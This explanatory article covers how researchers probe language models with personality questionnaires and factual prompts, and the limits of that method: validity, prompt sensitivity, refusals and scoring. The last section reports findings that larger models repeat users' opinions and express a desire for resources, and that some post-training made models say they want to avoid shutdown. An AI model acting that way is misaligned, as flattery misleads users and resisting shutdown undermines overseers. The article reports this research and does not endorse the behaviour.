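# Probing language models and dialogue agents with questions to characterise their behaviour and traits

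## What does it mean to probe a language model?

Probing a language model means giving it a structured set of inputs and scoring its responses as evidence of some property, such as a personality trait, a set of values or a tendency to flatter. Researchers took much of the method from psychology, including questionnaires. A typical questionnaire item is a statement such as "I worry about things", which a person rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A high rating on this item counts towards neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, irritable or low.

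If a chatbot replies "4" to that item, a researcher can't tell from the transcript alone why it gave that answer. The reply could reflect a general caution that would also show when the chatbot edits a file or gives medical advice. It could reflect only how people on the internet describe themselves, since much of the training text came from there. Or 4 may just be a common number after a survey question, in which case the chatbot would also have replied "4" to "I seldom worry".

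People measure language models' traits for practical reasons. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, point out that trait measurements could help developers track how behaviour changes between model versions, help evaluators compare systems on more than task success, and help users judge whether a system's way of working suits them. Safety is another motive. Companies and institutions now use these models in clinical decision support, financial advice and tutoring, and Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, describe the appeal of using a questionnaire to anticipate how a model will behave in those settings. A questionnaire takes far less work to build than a realistic test of whether a model takes reckless risks or caves in to a mistaken user, but it can replace such a test only if the answers predict the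 behaviour.

### How a chatbot arrives at a "4"

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a language model, in the modern sense, as a machine-learning system optimised to predict the next word in a sequence. In practice, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one of these tokens, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

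So the "4" on the screen is one draw from a set of probabilities. If the model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 5, 15, 20, 45 and 15 per cent, the average rating is 3.5, but a researcher who asks once may see any of the five numbers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token, without changing the model itself. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.9, the model in this example would reply "4" about 48 per cent of the time, at 0.5 about 70 per cent, and at 0.2 about 98 per cent.

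Developers train a base model only to predict text. Given the prompt "I worry about things", it might well produce another questionnaire item or a forum reply. Post-training, which usually involves example conversations and ratings of the model's outputs, turns the base model into an assistant that answers the user. A dialogue agent is such a model inside a program that alternates the user's messages with the model's own.

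The system prompt and the session also matter for probing. The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight, and it can contain instructions to act as a patient tutor or a gruff mechanic. A session is one conversation, and the model's input for each answer includes the earlier messages in that conversation. If a researcher puts sixty items in one session, the input for the last rating includes the previous fifty-nine ratings, which a separate session for each item would exclude.

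Kocielnik and colleagues varied the test conditions as part of the experiment. They ran models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, under three system prompts, and gave the questionnaire and the behavioural task sometimes in one session and sometimes in two. A score therefore describes a model under particular settings, which leaves open whether the trait belongs to the model or to the character it is presenting.

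### The parts of a probe, and what a probe can claim

Every probe consists of inputs the researcher chooses, a rule for scoring the outputs, and an inference from the score to some property. With the worry item, the input is the statement and its scale, the rule is to record the number, and the inference might be "this model is neurotic". Most of the disagreement in this field concerns the inference. Two researchers can agree on the transcript and the score of 4 but disagree about what they have measured.

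Question-and-answer probing uses only the model's answers. Activation probing estimates a property from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. A researcher might record the activations while the model processes anxious and calm passages, fit a simple classifier that separates the two, and then apply it to new text. This method doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, but the researcher still has to infer the property from the classifier's output, which may reflect vocabulary rather than anything that could be called worry.

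The inference can be modest or ambitious. The table sets out four claims of rising strength that someone might rest on the same item.

| Claim | For "I worry about things" | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This answer | The model replied "4" on this occasion | The transcript |
| A repeatable pattern of answers | The model agrees with statements about worrying across rewordings, orders and fresh sessions | Repeated and varied questioning |
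| A tendency to act | The model double-checks, adds warnings or avoids risky options in its work | Observation in tasks that never mention worry |
| An inner state | Something in the network functions as worry and helps to cause both the answers and the actions | Measurements of the internals, and experiments that alter them |

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. A model could reply "4" in a thousand sessions and still delete a user's files without checking. Conversely, a model that post-training has taught to deny having any worries may be extremely cautious in its work. For most safety purposes, the claim about how a model tends to act is the one that matters. A hospital can choose a model without settling whether anything inside it resembles anxiety, but it needs to know what the model will do with an ambiguous prescription.

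### Traits and the Big Five

Zhao and colleagues define a trait as a tendency that recurs across tasks and distinguishes one agent from another. Both conditions are necessary. If every model rated the worry item 2 on every occasion, the answer would recur but would not distinguish any model from the others, so it would not indicate a trait in this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) uses the example of temperance to distinguish two kinds of recurrence. A temperate person shows restraint repeatedly in the same kind of situation, such as meals in restaurants, which is stability. They are also expected to show restraint with drink, at home, at airports, alone and with friends, which is consistency across situations. Stability is much easier to find than consistency.

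Most work on the personality of language models uses the Big Five, the standard model of human personality. Its dimensions are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and trust) and neuroticism. The model grew out of the idea that a language will contain words for the personality differences its speakers care about. English has 17,953 trait terms, according to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter. Psychologists had people rate how well trait words from the dictionary described them, as *Personality Development during Teacher Preparation* recounts, and then applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many ratings. The BFI-2, a widely used questionnaire for measuring the five dimensions,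 has 60 items.

The five dimensions are thus a finding about how people differ from one another, and language models may not differ along the same lines. Kearns raises a related problem about what the "population" of models is. He notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the available models change quickly, so statistics that assume a representative sample may mislead.

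### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across items, occasions or forms of the test. Psychologists usually express it as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to +1 and is zero when two sets of scores are unrelated and +1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, for instance, students' scores at the start and end of a semester correlated at .54 or more on each of the Big Five. Part of a chatbot's consistency can come from its sampling settings. The imaginary model above repeats its "4" 98 times in a hundred at a temperature of 0.2, more because of that setting than because of any trait.

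Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The conclusion is normally about a construct, a quantity such as neuroticism or mathematical ability that nobody can measure directly in the way one measures height. Psychologists look for several kinds of support:

- Content validity concerns coverage. A neuroticism questionnaire made up entirely of items about worry would leave out anger and low mood.
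- Structural validity concerns whether the items hang together as the theory requires. People who agree with "I worry about things" should tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", and neither answer should have much to do with a liking for parties.
- Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Kearns's example is a pair of mathematics tests for language models, MATH and FrontierMath: a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. If the scores agree just as well with a geography quiz, the tests lack the companion property, discriminant validity, and may be measuring general test performance.
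- Predictive validity means that the score forecasts something outside the test. A high scorer on introversion should actually spend more time alone.

Convergent validity can be poor even for respected measures of human traits. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which self-control questionnaires correlated on average only .10 with laboratory tasks meant to draw on the same capacity. The tasks' low reliability may partly explain the weak correlation.

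These distinctions help clarify a current dispute over whether personality questionnaires are valid for language models. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites a series of studies that gave models Big Five and similar questionnaires as evidence that such assessments are valid and reliable. It also cites three groups, led by Dorner, Gupta and Zou, who argue against using self-report tests on models at all. The two sides may partly disagree about which kind of validity matters.

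*MindShift* (2025) gave the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory, to models from the Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 families. The researchers prompted each model towards or away from a characteristic and checked whether its scores moved in the expected direction. In the large post-trained models, the scores did so 98 to 100 per cent of the time for strong pushes towards the characteristic and 95 to 97 per cent of the time for pushes away from it. *MindShift* concludes that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. The result does show that the scales respond to the right instructions. But when a model is told to be anxious and then answers as an anxious person would, the only evidence is still its questionnaire answers. Establishing predictive validity would require testing how the model behaves outside the questionnaire.

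### Four kinds of evidence about personality

Psychologists use other evidence besides questionnaires. Zhao and colleagues use a standard division of the evidence into self-reports (what people say about themselves), informant reports (what others say about them), observed behaviour, and life outcomes (the records a person accumulates). For a worrier, these might be a questionnaire score, a sister's opinion, a count of how often the person rechecks the front door, and a medical file.

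Studies of language models have relied heavily on self-reports, because a questionnaire is easy to run on many models. For informant reports, researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that rates the first one's side of a dialogue. The judge can detect only the traits that appear in that dialogue. Behaviour is easier to observe in models than in people. An AI agent leaves a complete log of the steps it takes in a task, whereas psychologists see only parts of a person's day, and people act differently when they know someone is watching. Life outcomes have no settled equivalent for models, though a deployed model's record of complaints and incidents may be the closest.

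### Do broad traits predict single acts?

Psychologists argued for a long time about whether traits predict behaviour even in people. The argument began in earnest with *Personality and Assessment* (Mischel, 1968), a review of decades of research. Researchers had assumed that a more conscientious person would behave more conscientiously than others in nearly every kind of situation, but the data did not fit. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes one of the early disappointments, Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. Newcomb kept daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at table. The average correlation between the boys' extraversion in one situation and in another was about .14.

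W. W. Norton's chapter reports critics' view that the correlation between personality and behaviour reaches .30, or .40 at most. Kocielnik and colleagues, drawing on later meta-analyses, say that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about .20. A correlation of .40 is still enough to raise a forecaster's accuracy from 50 to about 70 per cent, and the chapter finds that the situation had effects of similar size in classic experiments on obedience and helping.

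Seymour Epstein's reply in 1979 was that single acts are the wrong thing to predict. What a person does on one occasion depends on mood, company and chance, and these influences tend to cancel out in an average over many occasions. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, trace the principle to the Spearman-Brown formula from the start of the century. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, then two averages, each over k comparable situations, correlate at

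R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With Newcomb's r of .14 and k of 21, R is about .77. The same assumptions also support part of Mischel's complaint, because even a real, measurable trait would be a poor predictor of what someone does in a single situation. An average over 21 situations would correlate only about .33 with behaviour in one further situation, and averaging over more situations could not raise that correlation above .37, the square root of .14.

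A language model's answers are easy to average, but asking the worry item a thousand times removes only sampling noise. Averaging over sixty different items is better, though all sixty belong to one situation, filling in a questionnaire. Epstein's argument requires averaging over varied circumstances in which the model acts.

Few psychologists still accept the strong claims made against traits in the 1970s. Mischel himself later argued that averaging works but loses information. In another summer-camp study, which he and Shoda describe, observers watched children for an average of 167 hours each and recorded their behaviour in five situations, including teasing by a peer, a warning from an adult and praise from an adult. The researchers compared each child's verbal aggression with the norm for each situation, which gave each child two profiles from separate sets of occasions. If a child's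 variation between situations were noise, the two profiles should on average have been unrelated. They correlated at .89 for one child and .49 for another. The first child was far more aggressive than the other children when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than average when a peer made a friendly approach.

A language model could have a profile of this sort. One model might be careful with code and careless with medical questions, while another might be the reverse, and the two would get the same average score for caution.

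## What did earlier language research learn about the limits of probing?

Researchers were probing language models for grammar and factual knowledge several years before personality questionnaires for chatbots became common. Most of that work dates from 2015 to 2021 and used models far weaker than today's. It still helps in judging trait questionnaires because researchers could check it against known answers, such as whether a word is a noun or where Dante was born, and so find out when a probe's results were misleading.

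### Probing classifiers

The probing classifier, described in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is an early form of activation probing. The language model turns a text x into a representation f(x), a list of the model's activations for that text. Without changing the model, the researcher trains a separate, much smaller program, the classifier g, to predict some property z of the text from f(x) alone.

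Suppose that z is part of speech. The researcher takes sentences in which linguists have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs them through the language model, and trains g to predict the labels from the resulting numbers. The researcher then tests g on new sentences. If g labels 97 per cent of the words correctly, that suggests, but does not prove, that the language model represents parts of speech.

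That conclusion may be wrong, because the classifier g is itself trained on thousands of labelled examples. If it can recognise the word "dog" from f(x), it can memorise that "dog" is a noun. High accuracy could mean that the language model has sorted words into parts of speech, or that the classifier learned to do so from the labels.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a classifier could achieve by memorising. They kept the sentences and the representations but swapped the real part-of-speech labels for meaningless ones. Each distinct word received one of 45 labels at random and kept it wherever it appeared, so "run" might be a 12 in every sentence. Nothing the language model has learned about grammar helps with this control task. A classifier can do well on it only by recognising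 words and remembering their labels. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

In an invented example, two classifiers each label 1,000 words. Classifier A gets 950 of the real labels right and 900 of the random ones, so its selectivity is 95 − 90 = 5 points. Classifier B gets 940 and 600, so its selectivity is 94 − 60 = 34 points. A is slightly more accurate, but B's result is better evidence about the language model because B memorises poorly, so information in the representation must account for much of its accuracy.

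Hewitt and Liang found much the same when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in f(x), scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible classifier, a small neural network with one hidden layer, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech.

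Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their ranking. Classifiers were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6), so the first layer seemed to represent parts of speech better. But the linear classifier's selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which would give a memorising classifier an advantage.

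Questionnaires don't involve training a classifier, but their scores also need a baseline. An average neuroticism rating of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing what rating the same procedure produces when there is no trait to measure.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property from a representation and learning the task. They defined the purpose of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

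I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's label, in bits, before seeing anything, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation. The classifier's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be lower than H(T | R). A better classifier therefore gives a closer estimate of H(T | R), and on this view researchers should use the best one available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people learning a language have to memorise its words.

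Their argument implies that a perfect classifier would measure a fact about English and reveal nothing about the model. The language model computes the representation f(x) from the sentence, so f(x) cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. It also contains no less, provided that different sentences always produce different representations, which is almost certain when each representation is a long list of numbers. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, though they did not offer a way to measure this.

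They proposed their own control, which compared the information in representations from BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, with that in fastText vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence. The difference is the gain from context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty. BERT gave more information than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On a harder task, labelling grammatical relations such as subject and object, the largest gain was about 12 per cent, again in English.

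Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction with the same mathematics. The classifier's cross-entropy is

H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where KL is the gap between the classifier's predictions and the best predictions anyone could make from R. A classifier can therefore have a low error because the representation is rich in information (a large I) or because the classifier has learned the task well (a small KL). Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that selectivity, when calculated from cross-entropy, and the gain from a control like Pimentel's estimate the mutual information with nearly the same error.

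Their experiments support this near-equivalence less strongly than their algebra does. Across more than 10,000 classifier settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was .16 in English, .09 in French and .14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as high agreement, because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gave correlations just as low. But two criteria that correlate at .16 will often favour different classifiers. Both sides agree that a probe needs some control.

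The point about ease of extraction also applies to personality. A model trained on internet text has information about how anxious, calm and boastful people describe themselves, and the *MindShift* experiments showed that a prompt can bring out whichever answers the researcher asks for. Researchers therefore learn little about a model from finding that it can give an anxious person's answers, and more from seeing which answers it gives without such a prompt.

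### Information that a model has but does not need

A probe can also find a property that the model doesn't use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that learn to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network judge these pairs. They trained one network on this control dataset and a second on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then trained classifiers to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

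If networks kept only the information they needed, the classifier should have done much worse on the network that did not need tense. In one typical design, it reached 82.8 per cent accuracy on that network and 82.9 per cent on the one that did need tense, where guessing would have given 50.

Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors that both networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent but remained almost the same for both networks. They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a and b, in which only the first letter mattered, and inserted a c into half of the strings at random. Classifiers could detect the c from the network's representations with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

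To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the property inside the model and observe the effect. Belinkov describes several such experiments. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations and found that removing an easily detected property could make little difference to the model's word predictions. In 2018, however, Giulianelli and colleagues had adjusted a model's representations in the direction that their classifier associated with singular or plural, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects. Classifiers do sometimes find features that a model uses, but their accuracy alone is not enough to show when they have done so.

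### Fill-in-the-blank questions

Other researchers skipped the activations and questioned the model directly, as a questionnaire does. The best-known early example is LAMA, a set of factual questions that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. It works as follows:

1. Take a fact in three parts: a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence.
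2. Write one sentence template for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]".
3. Fill in the subject and hide the object: "Dante was born in ___".
4. Have the model assign a probability to each of about 21,000 words as the missing word.
5. Count 1 if the correct word comes first and 0 if it does not, and average the results for each relation and then over all relations.

BERT suited this procedure because it was trained largely by filling in hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books. On the largest part of LAMA, which has 34,039 facts and 41 relations, the larger version of BERT ranked the correct word first 32.3 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0 per cent. BERT did much better on capital cities, at 74.5 per cent.

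Petroni and colleagues called such scores a lower bound on what a model knows. They had written one template per relation, and found that other templates worked better for some relations. A wrong answer might therefore come from an unsuitable question.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tested this by collecting alternative wordings from Wikipedia and from automatic paraphrases. BERT's top answer was Intel for "DirectX is developed by ___", but Microsoft, the correct answer, for "___ released the DirectX". Without any change to the model, choosing the best single wording for each relation raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1 to 34.1 per cent, and combining many wordings raised it to 39.6 per cent.

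Adding examples to a question also changed the answers. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, asked BERT to complete "Rodmarton is a ___". Rodmarton is an English village, but BERT's top answer was "farmer". When they put "Nantmor is a village" in front, BERT gave "village" a probability of 75.5 per cent. It could have copied that word from the example, but an unrelated example about an airport also moved "town" and "village" to the top. Ten examples per question raised the larger BERT's score on the main part of LAMA to 44.8 per cent. On a smaller set of questions about births and deaths, examples lowered its score.

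### When a correct answer is only a good guess

The lower-bound argument assumes that correct answers come from knowledge. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) showed in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* that this assumption can fail when a computer searches for the best prompt. Their method tuned the prompt on one set of facts and got 48.6 per cent right on a different set, the best result at the time. With the same method, a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which had learned nothing from text, still got some facts right.

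The prompt itself had picked up patterns in the training facts. In LAMA, the answer is "French" for 60 per cent of the questions about native language and "Antarctica" for 72 per cent of those about continents, so a prompt that always produces the most common answer scores well. Other patterns involve names. For example, anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. A simple statistical classifier with no language model scored 24.6 per cent from such patterns.

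Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the facts into those that a model could predict from the training facts alone and those that it could not. On the second, harder group, their tuned prompts scored 33.0 per cent and the original templates 24.3 per cent. So some of the improvement was probably real, though a subtler pattern in the training facts could still explain part of it.

Guessing also affected ordinary prompts. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) tested this by hiding the subject as well as the object, leaving "___ was born in ___". For most relations, the model's probabilities for the final word were close to those it gave with the subject in place, so the template largely determined the answer and the person's name only adjusted it.

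### Negated and misprimed questions

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models took in the whole question by inserting "not" into the LAMA sentences. BERT correctly completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but it also completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". It was more confident in the wrong answer, at about 74 per cent, than in the right one, at 61 per cent.

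In another experiment, they took questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly and put a single misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT now answered "talk". They called this mispriming, after experiments in which psychologists show people one word to influence their response to the next. The table gives the results for the larger BERT. The last three columns show how many percentage points its accuracy fell from 100 per cent.

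| Type of fact | Same top answer after adding "not" | Loss with a random word in front | Loss with a plausible wrong answer in front | Loss with 20 neutral sentences after the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 22.7% | 12.7 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Many subjects share one answer | 45.0% | 22.1 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Several answers are possible | 54.2% | 26.6 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Common sense | 31.3% | 52.1 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

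The plausible wrong answers made the test hard, because Kassner and Schütze chose them from words that BERT had already ranked highly. Even so, a person who knows that birds fly would not change their answer because someone had said "Talk?" first. Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT was mostly matching the question to similar sentences from its training text, in which "birds" and "fly" often occur together, with or without a "not" between them. They also point out that LAMA doesn't let a model decline to answer, so a random guess looks the same as a confident answer.

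These failures were temporary. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on simple artificial sentences, half of them negated, and it completed only about 20 per cent of new sentences correctly. After further training on sentences labelled "true" or "false", it classified every new sentence correctly. Current chatbots complete "Birds cannot ___" correctly.

The method is still useful. Asking the opposite question showed that a correct answer to "Birds can ___" need not reflect knowledge. Similarly, a rating of 4 for "I worry about things" is much better evidence if the model also gives "I seldom worry" a low rating. The mispriming results are also a reason to be careful about asking many items in one session.

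### From facts to traits

A control for a trait questionnaire would keep the instructions and the scale but use statements that don't describe a trait. For example, a researcher could ask a model to rate a statement made of invented words, such as "I plonder about glims". If the model answers "4" to both this statement and an item about worry, its answer about worry probably reflects a habit of choosing "4" rather than the trait.

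Phrasing is a harder problem for traits than for facts. Jiang and colleagues could tell that one wording was better than another because it produced more correct answers, but an item such as "I worry about things" has no correct answer. If a model rates it 4 and rates a paraphrase 2, neither score is a lower bound on the model's neuroticism, and the researcher has no obvious reason to prefer either. Researchers can at most use many wordings and report how much the scores vary.

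Even if the scores are steady, a model can have information without using it. Ravichander's networks carried information about tense that didn't help with their task, and a model's information about cautious assistants could have just as little effect on its work. Researchers who look for character traits in a model's activations face the same difficulty. In both cases, the best test is to change the supposed trait and see whether the behaviour changes too.

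## How is a questionnaire given to a model and turned into a trait score?

A trait score is usually an average of the model's ratings. Before averaging them, the researcher has to choose the items, write the text around them, and decide whether to include the model's earlier answers in the prompt and what to do if it doesn't give a number. Two teams can give the same questionnaire to the same model and get different scores because they made these choices differently.

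### Choosing the items and writing the prompt

Most researchers take their items from a questionnaire for people. The IPIP-NEO has 300 short statements, 60 for each of the Big Five traits, and the Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44. Psychologists have already tested these items on people, so researchers have human results to compare with. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, criticise earlier studies for using the popular Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which personality researchers avoid because of doubts about its reliability and validity. Researchers who want to measure something with no human equivalent, such as a model's willingness to be shut down, have to write their own items.

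The prompt then has to turn the statement into a question. Serapio-García and colleagues put an introductory phrase, such as "Thinking about the statement", before each statement and a description of the answer scale after it. They also told the model to answer as the person in a short self-description, for example someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. Many studies leave out the self-description.

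Next, the researcher decides whether to ask all the items in one session. In a single session, the model may simply continue the pattern of its earlier ratings. Serapio-García and colleagues used a new session for every item, so that neither the order of the items nor the length of the conversation could affect the ratings. The drawback is that this procedure differs from the one psychologists tested, because people normally fill in a questionnaire in one sitting, with their earlier answers in mind.

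### Reading the answer

The simplest method is to let the model reply and then search the reply for a number. This is closest to how people use chatbots, but the number can change from run to run, and some replies won't contain one.

A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can compare the answer options directly. In the earlier example, the most likely rating is 4 but the average is 3.5. The average keeps more information. If the researcher recorded only the most likely rating, a model that gives "4" a probability of 45 per cent would score the same as one that gives it 95 per cent.

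When a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, the researcher can use constrained output, in which software blocks every reply except the permitted ratings. Serapio-García and colleagues compared probabilities for Google's PaLM models and used constrained output for the other models. They acknowledge that freely written replies might reflect a model's behaviour more realistically.

Both methods can hide a refusal. If a model would begin its reply with "As an AI" 97 per cent of the time and with one of the five ratings the other 3 per cent, constrained output would still produce an ordinary-looking rating such as 4.

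### A scale of four items

The table shows how a researcher might score invented replies to four neuroticism items. The last two items are reverse-keyed, so the researcher subtracts their ratings from 6, which turns 1 into 5 and 2 into 4.

| Item | Agreement counts | Reply | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I worry about things" | towards neuroticism | 4 | 4 |
| "I get stressed out easily" | towards neuroticism | 3 | 3 |
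| "I am relaxed most of the time" | against neuroticism | 2 | 4 |
| "I seldom feel blue" | against neuroticism | 3 | 3 |

The score is (4 + 3 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 3.5. Without the reversal it would have been 3.0.

Reverse-keyed items also limit how much a model's habit of agreeing affects its score. A model that replied "4" to everything would score (4 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 3.0, the middle of the scale. A model with moderate neuroticism could get the same average, so researchers also need to look at the separate ratings.

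Suppose the model refuses to rate the third item because it is an AI and doesn't relax. If the researcher drops the item, the score is 3.33. If the researcher counts the refusal as a neutral 3, the score is 3.25. If constrained output forces a rating and the most likely rating is 1, the reversed value is 5 and the score is 3.75. With only four items, how the researcher handles one refusal can change the score by up to half a point.

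Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how refusals can make a score misleading. Anthropic staff were using a test of social bias with scores from −1 to 1, and some models scored a perfect 0. A colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. Reports of a trait score should therefore include the refusal rate.

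### Other answer formats

Rating scales are the most common format, but researchers also use several others. The examples below are invented.

| Format | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Rate "I worry about things" from 1 to 5 | Easy to score and compare with human results | A habit of agreeing, or of choosing one number, affects the score |
| Forced choice | Which is more like you: "I worry about things" or "I leave my belongings around"? | The model can't agree with everything | The score shows only which trait is stronger |
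| Scenario | You are about to delete some old files. Do you check them first? | Closer to the behaviour of interest | The model still only states what it would do |
| Open question with an LLM judge | How do you approach a task that might go wrong? | The model answers in its own words | The judge's errors and preferences enter the score |
| Chained interview | A series of questions, each following up the last answer | More detail, and a chance to clear up vague answers | Earlier answers influence later ones |

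Forced choice works best when the two statements are about equally flattering, because the model then can't just pick the nicer one. However, a model that is very anxious and very untidy could give the same answer as one that is neither, which makes it hard to compare models.

Serapio-García and colleagues object in particular to prompts written as interviews. Some earlier studies used a transcript as the prompt, in which a fictitious researcher questioned a fictitious participant. The model might answer differently because the text mentions an interviewer, and each answer depends on the ones before it. They also note that questionnaires and structured interviews don't always give the same results, even when psychologists use them to measure the same thing in people.

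### The first questionnaires for language models

Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, were among the first to give a standard personality questionnaire to language models. They used BERT and GPT-2, which couldn't follow instructions, so they turned the questionnaire's 50 items into sentences with a gap, such as "I ___ worry about things". The possible answers were "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always", which were scored from 1 to 5. For BERT, they chose the most probable word for the gap. For GPT-2, they calculated the probability of the whole sentence with each word and chose the most probable sentence.

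Caron and Srivastava then compared the scores with those of about 1,015,000 people. All the models' scores were within 26 percentile points of the human median. The comparison is loose because the original questionnaire uses ratings of agreement, not frequency. They also warn that a model might be biased towards one of the five words just because it was common in the training text.

Their main finding was that the scores depended on the text before the questions. They put a completed questionnaire item there, such as "I am never the life of the party", and measured how far the score for that item's trait moved on its scale of 0 to 40. The items that pointed most strongly towards a low score lowered GPT-2's scores by 7.3 points on average and BERT's by 3.4. Those that pointed most strongly towards a high score raised GPT-2's by 1.6 points and BERT's by 4.0. Overall, the expected and actual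 changes correlated at .54 for GPT-2 and .40 for BERT.

Some of the correlation could have come from copying, since the item in the context also appeared in the questionnaire. When Caron and Srivastava removed that item's influence, the correlations fell to .40 and .25. The models may also have misinterpreted double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself".

In another experiment, 404 people completed the questionnaire and wrote a description of their own personality. Caron and Srivastava gave each description to the models as context. The resulting scores correlated with the writers' own scores at up to .48 for GPT-2 and .44 for BERT. Both models were weak by today's standards, but their answers partly reflected the writer's personality. With different contexts, BERT's scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability covered almost the whole human range, so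 its score without context is a poor guide to how it would answer in use.

### Questions written by a language model

Also in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, for which they used a language model to write large numbers of questions that test for particular behaviours. Most of the questions have two possible answers, and an answer key marks the one that matches the behaviour. The score is the percentage of the tested model's answers that match the key. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back and to express a desire for resources. Some post-training also made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down.

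*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) examined the part of this collection that deals with risks from advanced AI. That part has about 24,500 questions in 16 categories, including desire for power, desire for survival and willingness to cooperate with copies of itself. People wrote about a third of the questions. For the rest, Perez and colleagues gave a model a description of the behaviour and some examples, had it write one new question at a time, and queried a model again to decide which answer matched the behaviour. Crowd workers checked a sample.

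The main advantage of having a model write the questions is speed. Anthropic reports that a model can write a set in minutes, while people need days or months. But people still have to check the questions, and the model can introduce its own biases and errors.

The 2024 review found many such errors. Some questions were missing, while others appeared more than ten times. Some answers included hints, such as a note that the option showed a system seeking power, or the words "DON'T PICK THIS". The power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories had inverted answer keys.

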